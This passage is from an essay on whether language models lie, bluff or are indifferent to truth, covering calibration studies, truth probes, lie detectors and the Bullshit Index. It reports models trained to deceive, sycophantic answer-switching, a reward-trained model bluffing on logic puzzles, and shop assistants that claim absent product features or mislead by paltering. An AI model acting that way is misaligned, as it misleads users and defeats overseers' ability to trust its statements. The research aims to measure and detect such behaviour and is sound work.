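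Reasons are also hard to observe. Frankfurt's original essay suggests a test that relies on them less. For most people, he says, the falsity of a statement is a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. For someone who loves lying, it is a reason to make the statement, and for a bullshitter it is not a reason either way. So one could imagine giving the speaker a true statement that would serve his purpose equally well, to see whether he would prefer it. If Jerry had tickets to a concert that evening, he would probably have mentioned the concert and been relieved not to lie. The children at the library would have no use for a true statement. Louise would have no preference between a true selling point and the rain, provided that both sold umbrellas. The verdict here also depends on what these people are like, but one could find that out by watching what they do.

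### Two questions instead of a list

The test makes it possible to separate what a speaker believes from whether the belief matters to what he says.

| What the speaker believes about the statement | The belief makes a difference to what he says | He would have said it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | An honest statement, or an honest mistake if it is false | The patriotic orator, if she happens to believe the cherry-tree story |
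| It is false | A lie, such as Jerry's excuse or the children's directions | A lie that is also indifferent to truth, such as Louise's sales talk or a flatterer's praise for an essay he thinks is poor |
| No view | "I don't know", or a guess that he presents as a guess | A bluff, such as the visitor who confidently points the way to the station |

The flatterer is like Louise. He wants the writer to believe the praise, so it is a lie. He is also indifferent to whether it is true, since he would have praised a good essay in the same words. A kinder critic who looked for something true to admire, and told a white lie only when he found nothing, would be closer to Jerry.

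A statement cannot be both an honest mistake and indifferent to truth. If the orator believes the cherry-tree story, she is wrong about Washington, but her error does not explain why she told it, because she would have told it even if she had known better. Indifference does not rule out lying, however, because someone who believes that his statement is false may or may not be influenced by that belief.

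Bluffs need separate treatment because the speaker has no belief for his statement to depend on. The test is whether his ignorance affects what he says. An honest person who didn't know the way would say so, but the visitor points as confidently as if he knew. He would still pass Stokke and Fallis's test, since he would have pointed the right way if he had known it. DeepSeek-V3 may be like him, if it would have given Kalai's real birthday had it known it.

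Other bluffers would not change their statements if they learned the answer. Reitsma describes three people who make a television commercial for a weight-loss pill that nobody has proved safe or effective. The commercial implies, without saying so, that scientists have approved the pill. Ed and Winnie know that this is misleading. Edwina is so absorbed in maximising sales that she has never wondered whether the pill works, and if she learned that it did not, she might well leave the commercial unchanged. Her statement has the faults of both absent belief and ignored belief, while the visitor's has only the first.

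Reitsma uses Ed to argue against making indifference essential to bullshit. Ed knows that the pill he advertises is unproven and presumably would not take it or give it to his children. Reitsma infers that Ed is not indifferent to the truth, although he is clearly bullshitting. But Ed's knowledge may have had no effect on what he put in the commercial, even though it affects what he gives his children. Reitsma distinguishes between indifference to truth in general and indifference on a particular matter, and one could extend the distinction to particular statements. Someone who cares about the truth at home can be indifferent to it at work, and a chatbot could likewise use what it represents as true in one answer and ignore it in the next.

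Indifference could still be a separate category if it were limited to speakers with no view on whether their statement is true. Kenny Easwaran's account, as Stokke and Fallis quote it, moves in this direction. On his view, people bullshit if they are not mainly trying to get the hearer to believe them by trusting their honesty, or if they are but have no belief about whether the statement is true. The second condition describes the visitor exactly and excludes Louise. A category based on it alone would be distinct from both lies and honest mistakes, but it would leave out the flatterer, whose behaviour is the nearest human equivalent of a chatbot that praises an essay it represents as poor. If the third category is meant mainly to deal with sycophancy, some of the clearest cases are already lies.

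It is therefore better to treat indifference as the answer to a second question than as a third category alongside lying and error. The first question is what the speaker believed, and the second is whether that belief affected the statement. The first answer does not settle the second, since Louise's lie and Jerry's have the same answer to the first question but not to the second. The visitor's bluff shows that a speaker can be indifferent without lying.

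With people, it can be hard to establish whether a speaker knew a statement was false and whether that knowledge affected what he said. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Frankfurt conceded in a 2016 *Time* article that it is often uncertain whether someone cares about the truth of what he says, and so whether he is lying or bullshitting. On his later view, the person could be doing both, but the uncertainty remains. For example, a memo may prove that an advertiser knew about a fault in a car when he called it safe. To tell whether that knowledge affected his claim, an investigator would also need to know what he would have written about a car without the fault.

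## Whether language models have beliefs that their statements could ignore

A chatbot that praises a weak essay may internally represent the essay as weak. If so, there is a good case that it made a false statement knowingly, as a flatterer does. If it has formed no view of the essay, the praise is a bluff, like confident directions from a visitor who has never seen the station. The praise reads the same in both cases, so classifying it requires knowing what happened inside the model and whether any of it should be called a belief.

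Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, quoted in Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), argues that a basic language model only predicts sequences of words. In his view, it contains knowledge as an encyclopaedia does but has no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she makes more of it by forming accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model may predict text better if it keeps track of what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument from prediction, along with the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what the models do. These replies show only that a model trained on prediction could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann say that whether one does is largely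 an empirical question.

### Reading the probabilities

The developers of a language model can read the probability it gives to each possible next word. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. It compared the probability a model gave each letter with how often that letter was right, and found that the largest models were well calibrated. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated.

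A model's confidence is harder to measure on questions without options, because the probability of a right answer is split among the many ways of wording it. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". On trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, the answers that the model rated above one half were right more often than its answers overall. Its judgement improved when it first saw several of its other answers to the same question. A model shown that it had given three different birthdays for Kalai, for example, would have some grounds for doubting each of them.

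They also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions worked well on questions like those it was trained on and partly carried over from trivia to mathematics and code, though they were poorly calibrated there. The predicted chance of success rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn how hard a question is for anyone rather than what it knows itself. They compared two similarly capable models trained on different texts, and each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

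If models can predict whether they will answer correctly, a model with no belief about someone's birthday may still represent that it doesn't know the date. If it then answers "3 July" without any warning, it ignores that representation, even though it has no belief about the date to ignore.

Preference training made the models' probabilities look badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment corrected most of this on several tests. This adjustment stretches or shrinks all the probabilities in the same way, so it can't change which option ranks highest. Preference training had apparently distorted how strongly the models favoured their answers without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful.

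The probability a model gives a word differs from its confidence in a claim. A good model should give "flat" a high probability after "Members of the Flat Earth Society think the earth is", whatever it represents about the earth. Asking the model whether a sentence is true avoids this particular problem, but the result is still a prediction of whether "true" or "false" would come next.

### Asking the model how sure it is

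Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence, which works even when a company keeps the model's internal numbers private. The difficulty is that the reply is one more statement, and a model that is indifferent to truth elsewhere may be indifferent here too. Economists have a similar problem with people and solve it with payments. Suppose someone announces a probability *x* that a claim is true, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her real confidence is *p*, her expected payment in dollars is

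1 − *p* + 2*px* − *x*²

The expected payment is largest when a person's stated confidence, *x*, equals her actual confidence, *p*. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents if she says 70% and only 70 cents if she says 100%. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this method fails with a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. A developer could use the same rule as a reward in training, but a researcher with a finished model can only compare its stated confidence with how often it is right.

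Evidence on how well language models are calibrated is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private questions. Several scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence, despite reasonable accuracy, while two scored better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest.

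Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give odds for each. Because the conjectures were open, no model could have memorised the answers. An audit removed 13 conjectures, and the model attempted the remaining 87. Its odds ranked them with an AUROC of 0.714, meaning there was about a 71% chance that it had given higher odds to a randomly chosen problem it settled than to a randomly chosen one it did not. Random odds would score 0.5. The model's stated confidence therefore carried some information about what it could do.

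Overconfidence is evidence that a model ignores its beliefs only if its internal numbers are well calibrated while its stated confidence stays high, as in DeVilling's trivia example. *ConfidenceBench* measured only stated confidence and left the comparison with internal numbers to future work.

### Training a probe on true and false statements

A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations, so it doesn't rely on what the model says. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an influential early probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They recorded a language model's activations as it processed about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. From these activations, the probe learned to estimate the probability that a statement was true. To check that it had not merely learned about particular subjects, they trained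 it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and it did well.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b, and their probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts. On negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that had found a representation of truth should have stayed near 82%, and one whose output was unaffected by the negation would have scored about 18%. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60% when they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not beyond them.

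They think more training data would help but would not remove the underlying problem. Researchers can only train a probe on statements whose truth they are sure of, and the true statements in such a collection are also commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe could detect either of those properties instead of truth and still pass every test. This matters for sycophancy, where the interesting cases are those in which the popular answer is false.

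Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels. Their method searches a model's activations for a feature that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation, as a consistent set of beliefs would. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to simple facts, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, because the probes had usually learned to detect which sentence contained "not". They add that consistency could never be enough to identify truth, because a probe for "true and widely believed" would also be perfectly consistent. The probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is either false or not widely believed always add up to 1.

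Even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She predicts prices correctly using only his advice, which she reverses. But her predictions are not his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own bad forecasts.

### Probes on more recent models

Later work has answered part of the complaint about negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) credit Bürger and colleagues with explaining the failure in 2024 by showing that truth occupies two dimensions of the activations rather than one. Other probes have transferred between quite different subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 against a program given only the wording of the statements. Both were trained on comparisons of numbers and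 tested on translations from Spanish. The program scored 0.49, about chance, and the probes scored 0.97. However, probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, as one would expect if it had learned whether the first number was bigger. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

There is also evidence that models store answers they don't give. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when some function of its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any measure based on its output. In all three models tested, knowledge was greater by the internal measure, with an average relative gap of 40%. We would expect this if models' statements sometimes ignored their beliefs. But the uncle example applies here too, because a trained function might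 extract information that the model itself never uses.

Ying and colleagues tested sycophancy, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They recorded its answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again while posing as a user with, for instance, a doctorate in mathematics, who said which answer he believed. They classified a switch to his answer as sycophantic lying. Probes each trained on one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers. A probe trained on all five kinds and the sycophantic answers together did well on all of them.

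Ying and colleagues infer that the model does represent when it is being sycophantic, but in a different way from other falsehoods. They suspect that training after the prediction stage makes these representations more different. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. But the model may have taken the user's degree as evidence and changed its view, which is reasonable when a mathematician disagrees. In that case, its answer was an honest mistake, and a probe for truth should not have flagged it. A test in which the user has a strong preference but no expertise would better distinguish the two explanations.

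Role-play causes a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who believe false things, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. To say that a chatbot ignored its belief, we would need to know whether a probe detects the chatbot's view or its character's.

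In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might still believe it is blue, and so be lying. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, with no sense of asserting anything false. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their statements were supposed to contradict.

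Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to lie about a hidden belief, and kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed a clear sign of that belief. They tested four lie detectors. Two were probes, one on the activations during the answer and one on the activations when the model replied to "did you lie in the last message?" The third used the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was a second language model that read the reasoning. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, for which chance is 0.5. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the first three detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, which read the reasoning, scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues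 had used the reasoning to select the answers, which favoured it.

They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector's failure to find lying is particularly hard to interpret when the question is indifference, because a poor detector would find nothing, but so would a good one if the model answered by reflex without consulting its belief. Cooney and colleagues also point to a circularity. Establishing that a model holds a contrary belief is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can detect some other way.

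### What would make a representation a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who tested the early probes, have proposed four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Three of them are accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right on plain matters that the model should know, because otherwise it can't help explain why the model performs well. Coherence means that a model that represents "seven is larger than two" as true should also treat "two is smaller than seven" as true. Uniformity means that the representation should work the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

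The last standard is use, meaning that the model must tend to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the representation. This standard is stricter than Google DeepMind's test, which requires only that a probe could find the factor.

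Recent models meet the first standard fairly well on simple facts, and the probes that handle translations and negations are some evidence for coherence and uniformity. The evidence for use is weaker. Ying and colleagues altered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the directions their probes had found, and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one on about 1,000 factual questions. Directions specific to one subject raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average. The direction common to all subjects, which had looked most like a general representation of truth, lowered the ratio by about 7%. So the information that best separates true from false statements across subjects may not be what the model uses to answer.

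### A belief on which nothing depends

The standard of use, under which a belief must play some part in producing output, creates a puzzle for anyone who thinks chatbots are thoroughly indifferent to truth. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a chatbot's activations that marks statements as true or false with near-perfect accuracy but has no effect on what the chatbot writes, even when they switch it from true to false. The chatbot would seem completely indifferent to truth, but by this standard the pattern is not a belief, so the chatbot is not ignoring a belief.

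Lying does not create the same problem, because a chatbot that always stated the opposite of what it represented would depend on the representation for every sentence, and switching the representation would reverse what it wrote. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that a model bent on deceiving would do better with more true beliefs, just as an honest one would. A model could therefore have beliefs even if everything it said was a lie, but not if it ignored them in everything it did.

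If a representation counts as a belief only if it affects the model's behavior somewhere, then Hicks and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT is always indifferent to truth can hold only if ChatGPT has no beliefs. Likewise, a high score on the Bullshit Index, which measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs, makes sense only if those beliefs affect its behavior somewhere else. This condition also creates a problem for any scheme that judges a system by what it knew. A chatbot that ignores its belief only when it flatters people might count as flattering them knowingly. If further training made it ignore the same representation everywhere, it would no longer have the belief, and its flattery would count as unknowing, although users would be worse off.

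If accurate information counted as belief whether or not it was used, total indifference would be possible, but encyclopaedias would then have beliefs too, which nobody accepts. It is more promising to ask what counts as use. With people, we look beyond what they say. A car dealer who tells every buyer that the engine is sound would not buy the worst car himself, so his belief guides his own purchases even if it never guides his sales talk. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could describe language models as having no robust way to act on the world, but developers have since given many of them tools to run code and operate software. A model that assured a customer that an engine was sound while ordering a replacement part for it would be acting on its belief while ignoring it in what it said.

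The standard also concerns what a model tends to do, which its actual conversations may not reveal. A chatbot that only talked to people who wanted flattery might never show a belief in its answers, yet answer accurately if asked neutrally. The puzzle therefore applies only to a representation that would not affect the model's output in any circumstances.

### Beliefs that a model ignores only sometimes

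Partial indifference avoids the puzzle because the evidence for the belief and the evidence for the indifference come from different outputs. A representation that guides a model's answers to neutral questions is plausibly a belief. If the same representation does not affect the model's answers when a user has said which answer he wants, then the model is ignoring a belief that its other answers show it has.

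The models that Cooney and colleagues trained show that a belief can shape one output and not another. One of them treats the user as female, using the feminine form of the verb when it translates "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is evidence of the belief that the denial conceals. The model's reasoning mentions that it should deny the knowledge, so the denial is a deliberate lie and not indifference, but the same comparison between outputs would also work for flattery.

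A convincing demonstration of ignored belief would have to establish three things about one model:

- When a user asks neutrally, changing the representation changes the answer.
- When a user wants a false answer and gets it, the representation still marks that answer as false.
- Changing the representation in that conversation leaves the answer as it was.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, altering the smaller Llama model shifted its preference between right and wrong factual answers, but only slightly. Their probes for ordinary truth did little better than chance on sycophantic answers. This could mean that the model's view changed along with its answer, or that the probes no longer detected its view. Researchers usually make a simpler comparison, treating the model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief, as the MASK benchmark of honesty under pressure does. Levinstein and Herrmann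 warn in an early paper that a model can base its reply on anything in the prompt, including how the question is worded, so no prompt is guaranteed to reveal what it really thinks. A neutral answer is good evidence of what the model represents in a neutral conversation, but only indirect evidence of what it represents under pressure.

Models use their representations to varying degrees, so how confidently we can say that a model ignored a belief also varies. If changing a representation altered 90 of 100 neutral answers but only 5 of 100 answers to users with a stated preference, it would be natural to say that the model had beliefs and ignored them to please people. If the change altered 5 of 100 answers in both settings, the representation would hardly count as a belief, and the flattery would be closer to a bluff. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold between these cases.

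## Measuring indifference to truth in language models

If researchers can estimate what a model represents as true, they can also measure how closely its statements follow that estimate. *Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang of Princeton University and colleagues, introduced a score for this, the Bullshit Index, in July 2025. A score of 0 means that a model's claims follow its beliefs exactly, and 1 means that they are unrelated to its beliefs. The researchers use the probability the model gives to a short answer as its belief, but leave open whether this is a belief in the philosophical sense.

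### The Bullshit Index

The index requires two numbers for each of many statements. The first is the model's belief, *p*, which lies between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question, such as whether a certain vacuum cleaner has a HEPA filter (a fine filter that traps allergens). They told it to reply with a single digit and recorded the probability that it gave to the digit for "yes". The second number is the model's claim, *y*, which is 1 if the model told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it told the user that it was false. Another language model read the conversation and recorded the claim. The index is

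BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

*r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *μ*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it affirmed, *μ*₀ is its average belief in those it denied, *σ* is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it affirmed.

Suppose a shop assistant answers questions about whether eight jackets are waterproof. He is 90% sure that four of them are and 10% sure that the other four are, so his beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.4. If he is honest, he affirms the first four and denies the rest, so *r* is (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.4 × 0.5, which is 1, and he scores 0. If he always says the opposite of what he believes, *r* is −1 and he also scores 0. If he is a flatterer, he might tell customers that seven of the jackets are waterproof and deny it only for one he doubts. His average belief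 in the seven is about 0.56 and his belief in the eighth is 0.1, which gives an *r* of about 0.38 and a score of about 0.62.

The liar's score of 0 is intended because Frankfurt's liar also keeps track of the truth. Liang and colleagues suggest using the sign of *r* to distinguish him from an honest speaker, but few liars are as consistent as he is. The flatterer told three lies about eight jackets, yet his *r* is positive, so the sign would group him with honest speakers.

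Someone who lies selectively can also look indifferent. Suppose the assistant dislikes half of his customers. He answers the others truthfully and deliberately reverses his answers to the ones he dislikes. The customers he dislikes ask about two jackets he trusts and two he doubts. His average belief is then 0.5 both for the jackets he affirmed and for those he denied, so *r* is 0 and he scores 1, but each answer depended on what he believed. The index describes a set of statements, and a high score is evidence of indifference only if the speaker was not lying selectively.

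Errors in measuring belief also raise the score. If the assistant is honest but a researcher misreads his belief about one trusted and one doubted jacket, *r* falls to 0.5 and he scores 0.5. The score also depends on the mix of questions. An assistant who affirms everything he believes and three-quarters of what he doubts would score about 0.55 in a shop where he trusts three-quarters of the stock, and about 0.72 where he doubts three-quarters of it. Two scores can therefore be compared fairly only if they come from the same questions.

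### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues used the index to study preference training in a simulated online shop. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, and a language model acted as the shop's assistant. The assistant had a list of each product's features, but the customer could see only the prices. The researchers wrote three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's list showed that the cheapest of three products had the wanted feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not specify. A cheap product with the right feature would please the customer most, so the assistant was under some pressure to claim that the product had it.

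The researchers tested two small Meta models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), before and after preference training that rewarded immediate satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list showed | Llama 3 before training | Llama 3 after training | Llama 2 before training | Llama 2 after training |
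|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one scenario, the cheapest microwave's feature list did not show whether it had a quick-start button. Before training, the assistant told the customer that this was unclear. After training, it said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest. The trained models gave more correct answers when the feature was present, but only because they almost always said yes.

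Training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues argue that the models' measured beliefs about the products did not get much worse, but that the models now claimed the products had features they rated as unlikely.

The table supports this without any measure of belief. The three versions of a scenario differed only in the information listed about one feature, so comparing them shows whether that information affected the claim. After training, Llama 3 claimed the feature in 97.8% of scenarios when it was present and in 67.9% when it was absent. The model must therefore have made the same claim in at least 65.7% of scenarios whether the list confirmed it or contradicted it, compared with at most 11.8% before training. The trained model was not wholly indifferent, since the list still changed its claim in at least 29.9% of scenarios,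 compared with at least 75.7% before training.

The experiment is less informative about preference training in general. The customer could not see the features, and the reward depended on the customer's immediate satisfaction, so a false claim was unlikely to lower the assistant's reward. Any chatbot developer who rewarded models this way should expect bluffing, but developers can choose other rewards. Liang and colleagues have proposed showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. The effects of the same training were also much smaller outside the shop. The researchers wrote a second test, BullshitEval, with 2,400 scenarios in which models act as 100 kinds of assistant, such as financial advisers and car sellers. On this test, the frequency of the four kinds of misleading language they counted rose by between 7.9% and 9.9%, compared with between 26.8% and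 57.8% in the shop.

### Lies and bluffs in the same score

When the list showed that a feature was absent and the assistant claimed it anyway, the claim looks like a lie, because the assistant had the correct information and contradicted it, apparently to get the customer to accept the claim. When the list did not specify the feature, the same claim was a bluff. Liang and colleagues call both "positive deception", and the index combines them.

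The lies are like Louise's, because the assistant had information that contradicted the claim and in most scenarios made it anyway. Many of the bluffs resemble Edwina's commercial for the untested pill more than the directions from the lost visitor, who would have given the right ones if he had known them. After training, Llama 3 claimed a feature when it was unspecified in 84.5% of scenarios and when it was absent in 67.9%, so it did both in at least 52.4%. At least three-fifths of its bluffs were therefore claims that it also made when it had been told they were false.

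Liang and colleagues also report that training increased deception more when the truth was unknown. This is true of the percentage-point rise, which was 63.6 points for unspecified features and 56.1 for absent ones, and of the comparison of odds that they tested statistically. In relative terms, however, false claims about absent features increased more, becoming almost six times as common, while claims about unspecified features became four times as common.

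The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward can make a model's statements depend less on what it has been told. But many of the statements that made the model look indifferent were also lies, so the experiment is poor evidence that indifference is separate from lying. Someone using Google DeepMind's short definitions could classify the claims about absent features as knowing and the claims about unspecified features as unknowing without the index.

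### When the index has no value

If the shop assistant tells customers that all eight jackets are waterproof, the index cannot be calculated, because there are no denied statements to average and *μ*₀ has no value. Yet he is more indifferent to the truth than the flatterer who scored 0.62. The formula also fails if all the beliefs are equal, because it divides by their standard deviation, which is then 0. For example, a model that gave every unfamiliar birthday the same low probability, and then asserted some and denied others, would receive no score. The index measures how far a model's claims ignore its beliefs, but it usually misses cases where the model has no belief to correlate with its claims. The formula also has no value for "I'm not sure", which is the honest answer when a feature is unspecified.

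Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, describe training that can push a model towards a single answer. They gave a small model logic puzzles about whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. The model received a reward of *b* for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. It received *r* for answering "underivable", but only if a checker accepted its list of everything that did follow. If the checker accepted a fraction *p* of these lists, an honest attempt at an underivable puzzle received *pr* on average, while a bluff always received *b*. No run that started with *pr* greater than *b* ended in bluffing. In runs where *pr* started sufficiently far below *b*, the model came to answer "derivable" to most or nearly all of the underivable puzzles.

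On puzzles with shorter proofs, a probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before this training could still distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles after the model's answers had stopped doing so. This resembles a model with an ignored belief, although the probe does not show that the model still used the information. The Bullshit Index would be undefined if the model never answered "underivable", and if it did so only a few times, the score would depend on those few answers.

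A related problem affects the index's highest published scores. On BullshitEval, Liang and colleagues report 0.952 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for its larger GPT-4o. These scores suggest almost complete indifference, but they come only from scenarios in which the assistant had been told something unfavourable, such as that a fund was very risky. Liang and colleagues asked the model whether it believed the unfavourable statement and checked whether the assistant had disclosed it to the user. A model that had just read the statement would probably give it a high probability every time, so its beliefs would vary too little to test whether its claims followed them. As Liang and colleagues say, an ideal model would disclose the bad news in every scenario. Its claims would then all be 1, and the index could not be calculated.

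That part of the paper also appears to contain a misprint. The table gives a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which by the formula would make the model's index 0.52. All six correlations in the table fit their index scores if they are a tenth of the printed size, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The researchers suggest that scores so close to the maximum may hide real differences between conditions.

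### Misleading people with true statements

The index cannot detect an assistant that misleads people while saying only what it believes. Liang and colleagues therefore also counted four kinds of language that earlier writers had associated with bullshit. Empty rhetoric is fluent text without substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers used to avoid a firm statement. An unverified claim is a confident assertion without evidence, and paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

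In one of their examples of paltering, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The assistant has a list of three models. Two have a HEPA filter, and the filter on the cheapest is not specified. Before training, Llama 3 recommended a model with the filter, at $302. After training, it recommended the cheapest, at $268, saying it "may meet your requirement". It mentioned the $302 model only as a more expensive alternative, without saying that it definitely had the filter. A customer would probably buy the wrong vacuum cleaner, though the assistant had said nothing false about the filter.

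In the shop, training increased paltering by 57.8%, more than it increased any of the other three kinds of language. It also made paltering more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind reduced the value customers got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. The estimated effect of paltering went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 afterwards, while the effect of unverified claims stayed at about −0.5 to −0.6. Weasel words did slight harm before training and none afterwards.

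A deliberate palterer, like the minister with her accurate growth figures, takes more care over the truth than a flatterer does. A palterer's explicit statements would give an index of 0. Liang and colleagues count paltering as bullshit because they follow the part of Frankfurt's account about manipulating an audience. The assistant in the vacuum cleaner example may have been less deliberate and simply learned that the word "may" pleases customers.

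Models also used more empty rhetoric and paltering when Liang and colleagues asked them to reason step by step before answering. For GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric increased by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Most models used fewer weasel words, while unverified claims increased by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased for two other models. Reasoning can help a model find a persuasive answer as well as an accurate one. These models reasoned because a prompt told them to, so the result may not apply to later models that developers have trained to reason on problems with checkable answers.

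Conflicts of interest had a more uniform effect, increasing all four kinds of language in the models tested. In these prompts, the assistant had to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and a company that wanted a sale. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither kind of prompt significantly changed the Bullshit Index of the two OpenAI models, whose scores were already close to the maximum.

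These percentages depend on who judges whether an answer contains paltering or empty rhetoric. In most of the tests, the judge was o3-mini, another OpenAI model. To check its judgement, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people and had ten of them judge each conversation, with 30 conversations for each kind of language. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. The human judges barely agreed by this measure, with an alpha of 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

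The participants' agreement about paltering was low because they saw only the conversation. Someone who does not know that the $302 vacuum cleaner has the filter cannot notice that the assistant left out that fact. The instructions to the judge model listed "might" and "could" as examples of weasel words, but an honest speaker uses the same words when he is unsure. On political questions, where weasel words were the most common of the four kinds, "some people argue" may accurately describe a disagreement.

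The judge model agreed with the majority of participants in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of participants agreed with each other. In a second study, 300 people saw its reasoning and agreed with 89% to 96% of its verdicts, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them. The studies suggest that the judge recognises obvious examples, but leave a good deal of doubt about whether it can reliably measure a difference of a few per cent between two models.

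The models are also old now. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the most recent models in the study are from 2024 and early 2025. Developers say they have made progress since. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less and is much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a company's assessment of its own product, and it does not measure whether the model's claims depend on its beliefs. Even so, the percentages in *Machine Bullshit* are a poor guide to how often current chatbots mislead people. The finding that training for immediate approval can weaken the link between a model's information and its statements is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns the reward used in training.

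### The MASK benchmark

Four months before *Machine Bullshit*, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had also compared models' statements with their beliefs, but to separate honesty, which is saying what one believes, from accuracy, which is believing what is true. Many tests that developers described as measuring honesty in fact rewarded models for knowing more. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) instead measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to.

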